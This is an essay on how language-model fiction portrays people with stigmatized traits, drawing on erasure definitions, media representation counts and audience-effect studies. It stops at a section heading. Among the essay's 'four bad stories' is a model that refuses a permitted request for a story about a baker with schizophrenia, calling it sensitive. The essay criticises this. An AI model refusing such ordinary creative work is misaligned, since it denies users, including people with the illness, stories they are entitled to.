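# How AI-written fiction portrays people with stigmatized traits

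## Stigma, stereotype and erasure, and how a language model writes a story

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People use such models to draft and revise fiction, prepare teaching materials and make up personalized bedtime stories, according to *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of how generated stories portray older people. Someone who asks for a story usually says little about its characters, so the model supplies details such as how old they are, whether they are ill or poor, whom they love, who solves the problem and who needs rescuing. Over many stories, these details form a picture of what kinds of people exist and what they are like.

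How fiction portrays people matters most for those whom others already look down on because of, for example, a disability, a mental illness, old age, poverty or a minority sexuality. A generated story can reduce such a character to a type, make the character implausibly admirable, or leave the character out. Critics can easily confuse these problems, but they need different remedies, some of which conflict. The request "Write a story about a man with schizophrenia who starts work in a bakery" can illustrate the differences. Schizophrenia is a mental illness whose symptoms can include hearing voices and holding false beliefs. The request specifies only the man's sex, illness and job.

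### How a model comes to write the story

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict the continuation of a vast number of human documents, including books, news articles and forum posts. To continue a story well, a model has to keep track of what the characters want and believe. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of a story completed by a model that had only been pre-trained. In the story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes her a lukewarm reference. The paper likens a model at this stage to an author.

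In post-training, developers adjust the model to make its answers more helpful and less often harmful. They may also add guardrails, which are separate classifiers or rules that screen prompts and outputs. The same model can have different guardrails. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company released in two forms, with different levels of safeguards.

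A short prompt for a story about a baker leaves the character's age, temper, family and fate open, and the model fills them in with what its training made likely. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that outputs converge on majority groups when a prompt leaves identity open. When a prompt does name a group, the training text may contain more writing about that group than by its members. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filters developers use to select "quality" text favor misinformed outsiders' views of a group over its members' own, and that post-training can flatten the portrayal further.

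### Stigma and stereotype

The Greeks used the word stigma for a sign cut or burnt into the body of a slave, a criminal or a traitor. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), applied it to any attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but he argued that the discredit lies in the relation between an attribute and what people expect of a given type of person. He quotes a professional criminal who checked that nobody he knew was around before entering a public library, which a middle-class boy would do without a thought. Goffman allowed that some attributes discredit people almost everywhere in a society, and his examples from the America of his day include mental disorder, addiction, homosexuality and unemployment.

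Goffman observed that a stigma makes us disregard a person's other attributes. The new baker may be funny, vain and good with dough, but once his colleagues learn his diagnosis, they see him as "the schizophrenic". Goffman also distinguished people whose stigma is already known or visible from people who must manage what others might find out. The baker's schizophrenia isn't visible, so a writer can build a plot around whether he tells the owner.

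Later researchers added the social consequences to the definition. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) uses a definition in which stigma exists when labeling, stereotyping, separation, status loss and discrimination occur together. All five occur if the owner learns of the diagnosis, begins to think of the man as a schizophrenic, assumes he is dangerous, keeps him away from the other staff, moves him from shaping loaves to washing trays and then cuts his pay.

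A stereotype is a fixed set of features that people attach to everyone who has a trait. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, use a stricter definition. For them, a statement stereotypes a group when it portrays the members as alike, sets them apart from other people, and makes the feature a mark of real membership. For example, "Gay men are not very masculine" implies that gay men are alike, that straight men are different, and that a masculine gay man is less authentically gay. They use the term "demeaning" for a remark that sets a group apart and lowers it without offering such a mark of membership, as in "Obviously bisexuals are messed up".

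Their definition covers good features as well as bad ones. They explicitly include glorification, such as "inspiration porn", a disparaging name for stories that hold up disabled people as an inspiration to everyone else. Goffman had noticed the same habit sixty years earlier. He wrote that people credit the blind with a sixth sense or a special understanding, and he quoted a blind woman whom someone had asked to endorse a perfume, presumably because they assumed she had an exceptional sense of smell.

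Stereotyping and demeaning are both forms of what researchers call representational harm, which a system does when it shows some groups in a worse light than others, degrades them, or fails to recognize that they exist. Allocational harm, by contrast, concerns goods and opportunities. A hiring program that rejects the baker because of his illness denies him a job. A story in which the man with schizophrenia is a menace doesn't directly deny anyone a job, but it repeats a belief that employers may act on. Corvi and colleagues argue that representational harm lies in entrenching a social hierarchy, and that this happens the moment the system produces the text. That is a strong claim, since it seems to cover even a story that nobody reads. A more cautious claim is that the harm depends on how stories affect readers, which would need to be tested in experiments with audiences.

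### Four bad stories

A story written for the bakery request can go wrong in at least four ways. One is the hostile stereotype. In its plainest form, the owner locks up the bread knives, and the new man mutters at the ovens and attacks a customer on the last page.

Or suppose he is a saint. He is endlessly patient and never late, the voices he hears give him insight into other people's grief, and by the end he has repaired the owner's marriage. This is a benevolent stereotype, a warm portrayal that still treats a person as weak, dependent or admirable merely for coping. It leaves no room for ordinary faults, such as being lazy or bad at baking.

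The illness can also disappear from the story. The opening line mentions the diagnosis, and the remaining two pages are about a sourdough starter. He could be replaced with any new employee without changing any later sentence.

Finally, the system may refuse to write the story. It apologizes, calls the subject sensitive and offers a story about a man "facing challenges" instead. A user with schizophrenia who wanted to read about someone like himself gets a refusal that a user asking about a left-handed baker would not.

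### What a charge of erasure requires

The vanishing illness looks like erasure, but erasure is hard to prove because the evidence for it is an absence. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) sets out six components that anyone alleging erasure has to specify. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) The paper defines erasure as the *de-emphasis* of a *target* within an *object of analysis*. That object ought to reflect some *base knowledge*, and the critic must compare it with an *alternative* that does less to reproduce certain *background conditions*.

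In the main example from Liu and colleagues, a program summarizes a news article about a police shooting and writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The summary is the object of analysis, and the target is the part the police played. The base knowledge is the original article, since a summary should reflect only its source. The proposed alternative is a summary stating that police officers shot and killed the man. The program's sentence de-emphasizes the target through its grammar, which leaves out who fired. The background conditions are a pattern that press critics have described, in which news reports play down police use of deadly force.

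A charge of erasure depends heavily on the alternative the text is compared with, since every text omits nearly everything. An omission is a loss only in comparison with a version that includes the missing thing, and it is a wrong only if that version is better. Liu and colleagues therefore require that the alternative still fit the base knowledge and contribute less to the pattern the critic objects to. When they reviewed nine NLP papers on erasure, they often had to infer the alternative from the measurements because the papers rarely stated one.

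Liu and colleagues also describe an omission that they declined to call erasure. An article reported that men posing as police officers in Edinburgh had robbed tourists, including a Chilean and two Chinese visitors, and that witnesses described the thieves as southern European. The automatic summary dropped every nationality. A fuller summary was easy to write, but they knew of no harmful pattern that the omission would continue, so they could not say that the fuller summary was better.

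Here is the same analysis for the baker whose illness disappears after the first line.

| Component | What the critic must state | In the bakery story |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what goes missing | The experience of holding a job while living with schizophrenia |
| Object of analysis | Where the loss occurs | The generated story |
| Background conditions | The existing pattern that the text should not continue | Fiction that shows people with schizophrenia as dangerous or not at all, and seldom as colleagues |
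| Base knowledge | What the text ought to reflect | The request, which names the illness, and what is known about how people live with it |
| Alternative | A better version | He asks for a later start because his medication leaves him groggy at four in the morning, and he has to decide whether to tell the owner why |
| De-emphasis | How the text falls short of that version | The diagnosis appears once and affects nothing afterwards |

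Some of these entries are better supported than others. The user asked for a man with schizophrenia, so the critic did not invent the target. The background conditions need evidence from outside the story, and without it the baker's case is no different from that of the tourists in Edinburgh.

Base knowledge is the weakest entry, as it is for generated fiction in general. Liu and colleagues raise the problem when discussing a 2024 study by Hannah Devinney, Jenny Björklund and Henrik Björklund, who asked models for stories about, among others, a Muslim woman going shopping. The problem is whether such a story should reflect the habits of a typical Muslim woman, who would not buy alcohol, or could be about any Muslim woman. The same doubt applies to the story about the baker. Some people with schizophrenia go for weeks without the illness intruding on their work, and a story about one of those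 weeks would be true to them. One story in which the illness never matters therefore proves little, but a hundred such stories would be much harder to defend. Researchers usually establish erasure from patterns across many outputs, although Liu and colleagues urge them to look also for cases where a single output is enough.

In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) distinguish two failures that this definition does not separate. A system can leave a group out entirely, or it can show the group in terms that belong to another, usually dominant, group, so that what is distinctive about it is lost. They reserve the word "erasure" for the second failure. If a user asks a thousand times for a story about a new baker and none of the bakers has a serious mental illness, the group is absent. The baker with the sourdough starter is an example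 of erasure, because he has the diagnosis but lives like a man without it.

Liu and colleagues' definition covers both cases because its target can be a group or an experience. This wider usage suits fiction, which can leave out a group or include its members but leave out their experience. The distinction still matters for fixing the problem, because adding more characters with schizophrenia would address their absence but not the portrayal of a man whose illness is named and never shown.

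### Avoiding one error by committing another

A developer who wants to get rid of the violent baker might penalize every story that connects schizophrenia with harm. The stories most likely to survive are the one about the saint and the one about the sourdough, and if the developer adds a cautious filter, there may be no story at all. If the developer instead requires the illness to appear in every scene, the man is reduced to his illness, which is what Goffman said a stigma does to people. Engelmann and Susser find both problems in the work of the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argues that a society can deny people equal standing either by attributing too much difference to them or by failing to acknowledge what is distinctive about them.

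Dhingra gives reasons to expect such conflicts in practice. Safety training rewards a model for behaving uniformly, while fair portrayal requires variety, so safety training can narrow the range of people who appear. Dhingra also cites a finding from medicine that leaving out a patient's age and race can avoid stereotypes but can also make diagnosis less accurate, because those facts are often clinically relevant. The paper synthesizes existing work without an experiment of its own, and medical diagnosis differs from fiction, so the paper makes the conflict plausible for stories but does not measure it there.

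Attempts to detect stigma automatically run into a related problem. The sample sentences in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* include a remark that people with schizophrenia are all violent and a complaint from someone whose landlord rejected an application after learning of a mental illness. Both contain stigma, but the speaker in the second is the person it was directed at. An honest story about the baker might need sentences like the second, and perhaps an employer who says things like the first. A filter that removed all such sentences would produce a story in which nobody in town minds that he has schizophrenia.

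Engelmann and Susser argue that an accurate portrayal can still reinforce a stereotype. They cite Safiya Noble's analysis of image search, in which a search for doctors returned mostly men and a search for nurses mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce but arguably still strengthened the idea that women belong in the lower-status job. Similarly, if few people with schizophrenia have jobs, a statistically faithful set of stories would show most of them without one. Engelmann and Susser concede that an idealized picture can also distort. They propose judging a portrayal by whether it helps or hinders people in taking part in society as equals, a standard they take from Fraser. They add that no metric can apply this standard and that the public has to debate it.

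That may be right, but developers test their models with metrics anyway, and a model can easily do well on a metric that tracks one error by making another. On a test that counts only violent characters, a model that never mentions the baker's illness after the first line would get a perfect score.

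## What media studies found about portrayals and their effect on audiences

Media researchers encountered misleading measures long before anyone tested a language model, and much of the field's theory came from attempts to describe what simple counts don't measure. Whether portrayals change what viewers think is a separate question that requires experiments.

### Absence, plot devices and inspiration

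In *Living with Television* (1976), the communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross gave the best-known account of what it means for a group to be absent from fiction: "Representation in the fictional world signifies social existence; absence means symbolic annihilation." The film journal Filmicon (2021) dates the phrase "symbolic annihilation" to Gerbner's work of 1972. Gerbner and Gross treated a season of television drama as a picture of society from which viewers learn who is common, who has power and who gets hurt. Viewers who have never knowingly met a member of a group have few other sources of information about it.

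Losing a single programme can matter a great deal when a group appears in few others, though no one programme can annihilate a group in this sense. *Pose*, a drama about New York's ballroom scene with several characters who have HIV, ended in 2021. The advocacy group GLAAD counted nine characters with HIV on American television that year and none in the 2025–26 season, even though people with HIV now live long, ordinary lives that would be easy to write about.

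The sociologist Gaye Tuchman widened the idea in *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978). *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her argument that media bias works through omission, trivialization and condemnation. Women were missing from much of television, and writers tended to treat those who did appear as childlike ornaments in need of protection or to punish them for working outside the home. *The Mary Tyler Moore Show*, a 1970s comedy, shows how subtle trivialization can be. Its heroine is a single woman with a good job in a television newsroom, so she would count as progress in any tally of professional women. Yet she calls her boss "Mr. Grant", while the men she works with call him Lou.

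Tuchman's broader use of the term, like the broad definition of erasure, covers problems that need different solutions. Adding characters can even increase trivialization if all the new ones are merely decorative.

Disabled characters, by contrast, have always been common in literature. In *Narrative Prosthesis* (2000), David Mitchell and Sharon Snyder argued that disabled people have remained socially invisible despite appearing constantly in print, because writers use disability as a crutch. It gives them a quick way to make a character distinctive and a source of metaphor, such as blindness for ignorance or a twisted body for a corrupt state. In the typical plot they described, the story reveals a difference, explores its origin and its effects on the person, and makes it central to events. The rest of the story repairs the difference by curing it, rescuing the person from disapproval,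 killing the person, or finding a new value in their way of living.

Hans Christian Andersen's "The Steadfast Tin Soldier", which Mitchell and Snyder discuss, follows this plot closely. Twenty-five soldiers are cast from an old tin spoon, but the metal runs out before the last one has a second leg. His missing leg starts the plot, and the other twenty-four soldiers have no story of their own. He falls from a window, sails down a gutter and is swallowed by a fish, and the story ends after he melts in a stove.

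The idea explains what is wrong with the violent baker in the first section better than the word "negative" does. His schizophrenia seems to explain the attack, so the writer never has to work out why this man would attack this customer. The idea also applies to some kinder stories. If the baker is ill only so that the owner can learn tolerance, his illness is still just a plot device.

Stella Young, an Australian comedian and journalist who used a wheelchair, criticized one of these kinder stories, which she called inspiration porn, in her talk *I'm not your inspiration, thank you very much* (2014). She argued that it uses disabled people to make everyone else feel that their own lives could be worse. When she was fifteen, a member of her community wanted to nominate her for an achievement award, but her parents pointed out that she hadn't achieved anything. Years later, when she was teaching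 teenagers about law, a boy asked when she was going to start her speech. He assumed that a woman in a wheelchair at the front of a school must have come to inspire people. Young objected both to these low expectations and to the slogan that the only disability is a bad attitude, because it blames disabled people for barriers such as stairs.

R. J. Palacio's children's novel *Wonder* (2012) ends with a similar award. August, a boy with severe facial differences, finishes his first year at school, and the head gives him a medal while the audience stands and applauds. August thinks he is an ordinary kid who got through the fifth grade. His doubts complicate the scene, and a reader could reasonably take them as Palacio's comment on it, but they don't change what he is rewarded for.

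In *Black Art and the Burden of Representation* (1990), prompted by a London exhibition of Black and Asian artists, the British critic Kobena Mercer argued that institutions that admit very few minority artists leave each of them with the impossible job of speaking for their whole group. *My Beautiful Laundrette* (1985), written by Hanif Kureishi, is an example from film. Its hero is a young British Pakistani man who runs a laundrette with his white boyfriend, and one of his relatives deals drugs. Some Pakistani groups protested against the film. Audiences would have concluded little about white people from a drug dealer in a story about a white family, because they had seen thousands of other white characters. Emory University's *Defining Representation* links the burden to the scarcity and importance of minority portrayals, and quotes the film scholar Ella Shohat's argument that groups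 denied a say in how art shows them have usually lacked a say in politics too.

Mercer's point affects how one should read a generated story. If bakers with schizophrenia appeared regularly and varied between stories, a lazy or violent one would imply nothing about the rest. When a model rarely writes such characters, the few it does write have to represent the whole group.

### The case against positive images

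Several of the scholars who did most to expose stereotypes thought it was a mistake to respond to bad portrayals by demanding good ones.

In *The Spectacle of the "Other"* (1997), the cultural theorist Stuart Hall argued that reversing a stereotype does not necessarily overturn it. His example was the Black private detective in *Shaft* (1971), who is tough, stylish and sexually confident, and takes orders from nobody. This hero reversed the stereotype of the servile Black man but could confirm another, that Black men are violent and oversexed. Hall saw more merit in adding positive images, because they widen the range of what audiences see, but he objected that they leave the opposition between good and bad types in place. The negative images remain available, and a viewer can take the good character as the exception.

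Hall had earlier praised *My Beautiful Laundrette* for not flattering the people it portrays. He quoted Kureishi's view that serious writing about a mixed society cannot apologize or idealize, and that no group has a monopoly on virtue.

Richard Dyer, a film historian who wrote early studies of gay characters, objected to the demand on different grounds. *The Role of Stereotypes* argues that types are a normal part of how people think and tell stories, since a character with two lines has to be recognizable at once. In his view, the important questions are who controls the types and whose interests they serve. A campaign for respectable gay characters may also ask for characters whose gayness does not show. A film that met this request would have no effeminate men, and effeminate gay men could reasonably feel that the improvement had been made by excluding them.

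Ella Shohat and Robert Stam, in *Unthinking Eurocentrism* (1994), added that a character's good qualities can distract from how a film is structured. *Cry Freedom* (1987) portrays the South African activist Steve Biko with great admiration, but he dies partway through, and much of the film follows the escape of his friend, a white journalist. A critic who only listed Biko's virtues would miss that the story is largely the journalist's. Shohat and Stam also thought that portraying minority heroes as flawless shows a lack of confidence, since no community believes itself to be perfect.

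The reply is that these worries come easily to people whom the bad images do not endanger. Shohat and Stam accepted much of this reply. They observed that an insulting picture of a powerful group may annoy its members, while an insulting picture of a weak group is on a continuum with hostile policy and physical attack. Repetition also matters. Television and film have killed off queer characters so often that viewers call the pattern "bury your gays", and well-known examples include Tara in *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* and Lexa in *The 100*. Either death could be defended as good drama, but defending one script does not answer the complaint of a viewer who has seen every such couple end in a death.

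Hall, Dyer, Shohat and Stam objected to idealization, and their opponents object to a repeated insult. A wider range of characters, including some bad ones whose faults have nothing to do with the trait, would satisfy both sides. They disagree about what to do while the range is still narrow. Someone who believes that every hostile portrayal adds to prejudice will want fewer of them now, even if that means some dull, idealized characters. Audience research can test that belief. It can also test part of the critics' objection to idealization, which assumes that flattering portrayals leave prejudice unchanged.

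### Who appears on screen

The range of portrayals on American television has recently narrowed. GLAAD, which has tracked LGBTQ characters for two decades, counted 489 regular and recurring ones in scripted series during the 2024–25 season. *TV Lost a Quarter of Its LGBT+ Characters* (Miss Information, 2026), an article on a Philadelphia listings site, reports a total of 369 for 2025–26, a fall of a quarter. *Trans Characters Are Vanishing From TV Next Season, GLAAD Study Finds* (Patton, 2026) gives 386. The lower figure is probably right, because *New GLAAD report reveals steep decline in LGBTQ+ TV representation* (Piccoli, 2026) reports a loss of 120 characters, which matches a fall from 489 to 369.

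Trans characters fell from 33 to seven. According to Patton, three of the seven appeared in series that have ended or been canceled, and four in limited series, including one about the murderer Ed Gein. None of them will return. With seven trans characters in a season, each is a seventh of the trans characters viewers see, and the burden of representation Mercer described is close to its maximum.

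The press reports give conflicting figures for the smaller groups, so these figures are too uncertain to rely on. Miss Information reports a 14 percent drop in lesbian characters and a 5 percent drop in bisexual characters, while Piccoli reports increases in both. Out's *LGBTQ+ characters hit an all-time low on TV* (2026) and Miss Information both report that the share of characters of color fell to 44 percent, while Piccoli puts it at 36 percent.

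Part of the overall decline came from the broadcast networks premiering fewer primetime shows, 56 compared with 66 the year before. But Miss Information reports that the number of LGBTQ characters fell about twice as fast as the number of shows, so lower production explains only part of the decline. Kennedy's *LGBTQ+ Representation on Primetime TV Has Grown Thanks to These Shows* gives the record as 637 characters, in 2021–22. The latest total is 42 percent below that peak but still about a third higher than ten years ago.

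LGBTQ representation in film has also risen and then fallen. GLAAD's *2026 Where We Are in Film* (2026) reports that the share of films with LGBTQ characters grew by almost 70 percent between GLAAD's first study in 2013 and the one it published in 2025. mxdwn Movies' *LGBTQ Representation In Film Declines For Third Year, Per GLAAD Study* (2026) describes a third consecutive year of decline, with no LGBTQ characters in 19 animated and family films released in 2025.

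The Annenberg Inclusion Initiative, a research group at the University of Southern California, examines the 100 top-grossing films of each year. It found that 2.4 percent of speaking characters had a disability in 2015, according to its *Disability*, and the same percentage in 2024, according to Disability Scoop's *Disability Representation In Movies Largely Stagnant* (2025). Women, the group Tuchman wrote about, had 33.6 percent of speaking roles in the top films of 2025, and their share has stayed near a third since 2007, according to TheWrap's *Only One-Third of Speaking Roles in 2025's Top Films Were Women*.

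Disability looks less neglected when researchers count actors rather than characters. UCLA's *Hollywood Diversity Report 2026* (2026) compares actors in streaming films with the population, in which at least 26 percent of adults have a disability. The share of actors with known disabilities was lower, but more than half that figure. The choice of what to count largely explains the gap between the two findings. An actor with dyslexia or chronic pain can play a character who has neither, and an audience would learn nothing about disability from the performance.

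The Annenberg researchers' *Mental Health Conditions in Film & TV* (2019) found that only 1.7 percent of characters in the top films of 2016 had a mental health condition, and that 46 percent of those characters committed violence. The charge of erasure against the bakery story needed outside evidence of this kind.

All of these counts depend on a standard for how many characters from a group there should be. Researchers usually use the group's share of the population, which is simple but hard to justify for any particular story. Wingate and colleagues used audience expectations instead in a study of whether language models mention religion when answering everyday ethical questions. They asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect religion to come up, then compared their responses with the answers of 27 models. All 27 mentioned religion less often than people expected, partly because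 the researchers had selected the 150 questions with the largest mismatch from a pool of 343. Audience expectations could still be a suitable standard for fiction, since people don't expect every story to match the makeup of the population. However, audiences raised on narrow fiction may have learned to expect little representation.

### Queer heroes and the pull towards the fool

In *The queer Hero versus the Fool bias of the queer trait*, Fehr, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) studied what characters are like rather than how many there are. They used about 72 million ratings from volunteers on a quiz website, covering 2,000 characters from 341 films, television series and books. The volunteers rated each character on 464 scales between opposite adjectives, such as playful and serious, or heroic and villainous. One scale ran from straight to queer, and each character had on average 86 ratings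 on it. The researchers also identified 125 characters as queer in the original stories, with the help of a fan-written encyclopedia.

To find character types in such a mass of ratings, Fehr and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard method for compressing a large table. It finds the few directions in which the rows of the table differ most. Here the rows are characters, and the directions come out as pairs of opposites: Fool and Hero, Angel and Demon, Traditionalist and Adventurer, and three more. Each of the 464 scales gets a weight in each direction. A character's position between Fool and Hero is then a weighted sum,

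*position = (rating on scale 1 × weight of scale 1) + … + (rating on scale 464 × weight of scale 464)*.

The results look contradictory. The characters rated most queer are typically Heroes, Angels and Adventurers. Yet across all 2,000 characters, the queer end of the straight–queer scale leans strongly towards Fool and away from Hero.

The straight–queer scale is only one of 464 terms in the weighted sum. For Raymond Holt, the stern gay police captain in *Brooklyn Nine-Nine*, that term moves the score slightly towards Fool, but his high ratings for qualities such as wisdom and competence move it much further the other way, so he is classed as a Hero. Across the whole collection, though, characters whom viewers see as straighter tend to be more heroic. Prominence probably matters as well. Fehr and colleagues suggest that the best-known characters may be more strongly written, or that viewers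 may find memorable characters more heroic. A list of the most famous queer characters would therefore make queer characters in general seem more heroic than they are.

Among the hundred male characters with the highest queer ratings, the typical one was closer to Fool and to Diva than characters in most other groups. Female characters with high queer ratings did not show this pattern. The pattern among men fits the old use of gay men as comic relief, although Holt is an example of how much individual characters vary.

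Many queer characters also had some of their most extreme ratings on the straight–queer scale, while straight characters' most extreme ratings were spread across a wide variety of scales. Goffman's observation that a stigma crowds out a person's other attributes would predict this. Selection explains some of it, because the researchers chose one group of characters for their extreme scores on the straight–queer scale. But the 125 characters from the fan encyclopedia, whom they chose in another way, showed the same concentration.

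Some of the other associations are weaker than they sound. Queer characters often scored high for "gross", which Fehr and colleagues treat as a sign of stereotyping. But the hygienic–gross scale was also prominent in the straight groups, and it ranked only 246th in closeness to the straight–queer scale. The closeness of "unpatriotic" and "traitorous" to "queer" is harder to dismiss, and it recalls the Cold War, when the American government forced out gay employees as security risks.

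Volunteers rated the characters, so the ratings reflect the raters' own prejudices as well as the writing. Most of the stories are popular Western films and series. The scale also treats queer and straight as opposites, and some entries in the fan encyclopedia are speculative. The study still bears directly on generated fiction, because a language model trained on many authors learns the tendencies common to their work as well as the memorable exceptions. Fehr and colleagues warn against training on such collections blindly, but they did not test whether models reproduce the lean towards Fool.

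### What portrayals do to audiences

Gerbner and Gross compared people who watched a lot of television with people who watched little, and found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their chance of encountering violence. But heavy viewers also differ in age, income and neighborhood, which could explain the result. When the sociologist Michael Hughes controlled for several such differences at once in a 1980 reanalysis, most of the relationship disappeared. Filmicon lists this among the criticisms the theory has faced since, although the phrase "symbolic annihilation" remained in use.

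Research had already established that meeting members of another group tends to reduce prejudice against them. In *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis* (2005), Edward Schiappa, Peter Gregg and Dean Hewes proposed that watching them on television might have a similar effect, because viewers often react to characters as if they knew them, which psychologists call a parasocial relationship. They studied students who watched *Six Feet Under*, a drama with a gay funeral director among its leads, *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy*, a makeover show, or a performance by the comedian Eddie Izzard, who then described herself as a transvestite. In all three studies, watching was associated with lower scores on prejudice questionnaires.

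*Can One TV Show Make a Difference?* (2006), a companion study, surveyed 245 students about the comedy *Will & Grace*. The more often students watched the show, the less prejudice against gay men they reported, and the link was strongest among those who knew the fewest gay people. The theory predicts this pattern, because a fictional gay acquaintance should matter most to someone who has none in real life. A survey cannot rule out the opposite explanation, that people who dislike gay men avoid the show.

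The same process can also increase prejudice. Damian Scarf and colleagues (2020) compared viewers of *Joker*, in which a lonely man with a mental illness becomes a murderer, with viewers of *Terminator: Dark Fate*, an equally violent action film that does not concern mental illness. Before and after the film, the 164 participants completed a scale of prejudice toward people with mental illness, which includes how much they want to avoid such people and how unpredictable they think they are. Prejudice rose only among those who saw *Joker*. Because the study used just one film of each kind, something else about *Joker*, such as its bleak mood, could explain the difference, but there is an earlier result like it.

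In *Impact of a Television Film on Attitudes Toward Mental Illness* (1989), Otto Wahl and J. Yonatan Lefkowits showed college students a television film about a man who kills his wife while on leave from a psychiatric hospital. Afterwards, these students held harsher attitudes toward mental illness than students who had seen an unrelated film. Some of them had also seen a message saying that violence is not characteristic of people with mental illnesses, but it made no detectable difference. If a model writes about a violent baker with schizophrenia, adding a sentence that most people with schizophrenia are peaceful probably does little to undo the portrayal's effect on readers.

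John Banas, Elena Bessarabova and Zachary Massey pooled studies of this kind in *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* (2020). Prejudice had an average correlation of −0.23 with positive contact through media and 0.31 with negative contact, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. If half of a large group saw a positive portrayal and half did not, a correlation of −0.23 would mean that roughly 60 of every 100 viewers fell in the less prejudiced half of the whole group, compared with about 40 of every 100 non-viewers.

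That is about as large as the effect of meeting people in person. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) found an average correlation of −0.21 between contact and prejudice across 515 studies. It would be surprising if watching a sitcom for an evening changed attitudes as much as knowing a colleague or neighbor, and there are reasons to distrust the comparison. Media studies often measure attitudes within minutes of viewing, when participants can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck et al., 2021) reviewed 418 experiments on many methods and found that most tested brief interventions with unclear long-term effects. It also found signs that journals had published successes more readily than failures, which would inflate any average. The true effects of portrayals are therefore likely to be smaller than the pooled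 figures suggest, though there is little reason to think they are zero.

Negative portrayals had a larger average effect than positive ones, which gives some support to those who wanted to remove hostile images first. The support is weak because the studies of negative portrayals covered news reports as well as fiction, and looked at different groups from the studies of positive portrayals.

### How long effects last, and whether they replicate

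Few researchers have followed up with participants to see whether a portrayal's effect lasts. Sohad Murrar and Markus Brauer did so in *Entertainment-Education Effectively Reduces Prejudice* (2018). White Americans watched episodes of either *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a comedy about Muslims in a small Canadian town, or *Friends*. Those who saw *Little Mosque* showed less prejudice against Arabs and Muslims, and the difference remained four weeks later. The characters in *Little Mosque* are varied and sometimes foolish, so the study is also modest evidence that a portrayal can reduce prejudice without being flattering.

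In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck had Rwandan communities listen to one of two radio soap operas for a year. One was about conflict and reconciliation between two fictional villages, with obvious parallels to the 1994 genocide, and the other was about health. The reconciliation story did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it did change what they thought other people considered acceptable, for example about marriage between groups, and how they behaved when they had to make a shared decision. A questionnaire about private feelings would have missed most of these effects. The finding also suggests that fiction may influence people partly through their sense of what everyone else is hearing, which requires an audience that shares the same story.

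There is even less evidence on written fiction. Loris Vezzali and colleagues (2015), in *The Greatest Magic of Harry Potter*, had Italian primary school children discuss passages from the novels once a week for six weeks. Children who read passages about bigotry against non-magical families had better attitudes to immigrants afterwards, but only if they identified with Harry. The experiment had 34 children, far too few to be conclusive. A more famous study, published in *Science* in 2013, reported that reading a short passage of literary fiction makes people better at recognizing what others feel, but Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with several hundred participants and found no improvement. The test measured a skill rather than prejudice, but it involved the same sort of exposure as reading a single AI-generated story.

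Most of this work also measures how audiences feel about a group, which is a poor test for a benevolent stereotype. On a questionnaire about warmth towards disabled people, an inspirational film will score as a success. But Young complained about people who felt warmly towards her and assumed that she had come to inspire them. To detect that assumption, researchers would have to ask viewers whether they would hire a disabled person, take orders from one or expect one to be good at a job.

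The people portrayed may react differently from everyone else. In *Of Warrior Chiefs and Indian Princesses* (2008), Stephanie Fryberg and colleagues showed Native American students familiar images such as Disney's Pocahontas and a baseball team's mascot. The students' associations with the images were mostly positive, but students who saw such images reported lower self-esteem, thought less of their community, and described fewer achievements when they imagined their own futures. The students saw pictures briefly rather than reading stories, but the results still count against the view that a portrayal is harmless if the people it shows don't mind it.

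Experiments are least useful for studying the effects of a group's absence from the screen. A researcher can show one group *Joker* and another *Terminator*, but no single screening can reproduce years of viewing in which an ordinary man with schizophrenia never appears. Nicole Martins and Kristen Harrison came closer in *Racial and Gender Differences in the Relationship Between Children's Television Use and Self-Esteem* (2012), which followed 396 children for a year. More television predicted falling self-esteem among Black children and white girls, and rising self-esteem among white boys. The pattern is consistent with white boys having more television heroes to identify with, but Martins and Harrison did not record which characters each child had watched.

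None of these experiments used a story written by a language model. *Can AI Tell Good Stories?* (Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu, 2024) examined how absorbing and persuasive readers found stories by ChatGPT, but it studied persuasion in general, not prejudice. Results from film and television may not carry over to generated stories. Millions of people watched *Joker* and could argue about it afterwards, whereas a generated story may have one reader, who chose its subject and may have asked for changes. That reader cannot know that the model gave a thousand other people much the same violent baker. Researchers could test the effect of such stories without much difficulty by randomly assigning readers different generated versions of the bakery story, including one in which the man is simply mediocre at baking, and asking them a month later whether they would work alongside him.

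## Who appears when the prompt names no trait

An unspecified prompt, such as "Write a story about someone who starts work in a bakery", states none of the character's traits. Researchers can find a model's defaults, the traits it supplies when nobody asks for any, by sending the same prompt hundreds of times and counting which traits appear. For example, *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* found mostly younger protagonists when the prompts left age open, a pattern that requests for stories about older people could not have revealed.

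Judging whether a group is underrepresented or overrepresented requires a standard for how often it should appear. For a prompt such as a sitcom about a young professional in New York, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) considers using either equal numbers of men and women or the proportions in a large collection of sitcoms written by people. By the second standard, a model that matched those proportions would count as unbiased even if the sitcoms themselves were skewed.

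### Reading identity from names and pronouns

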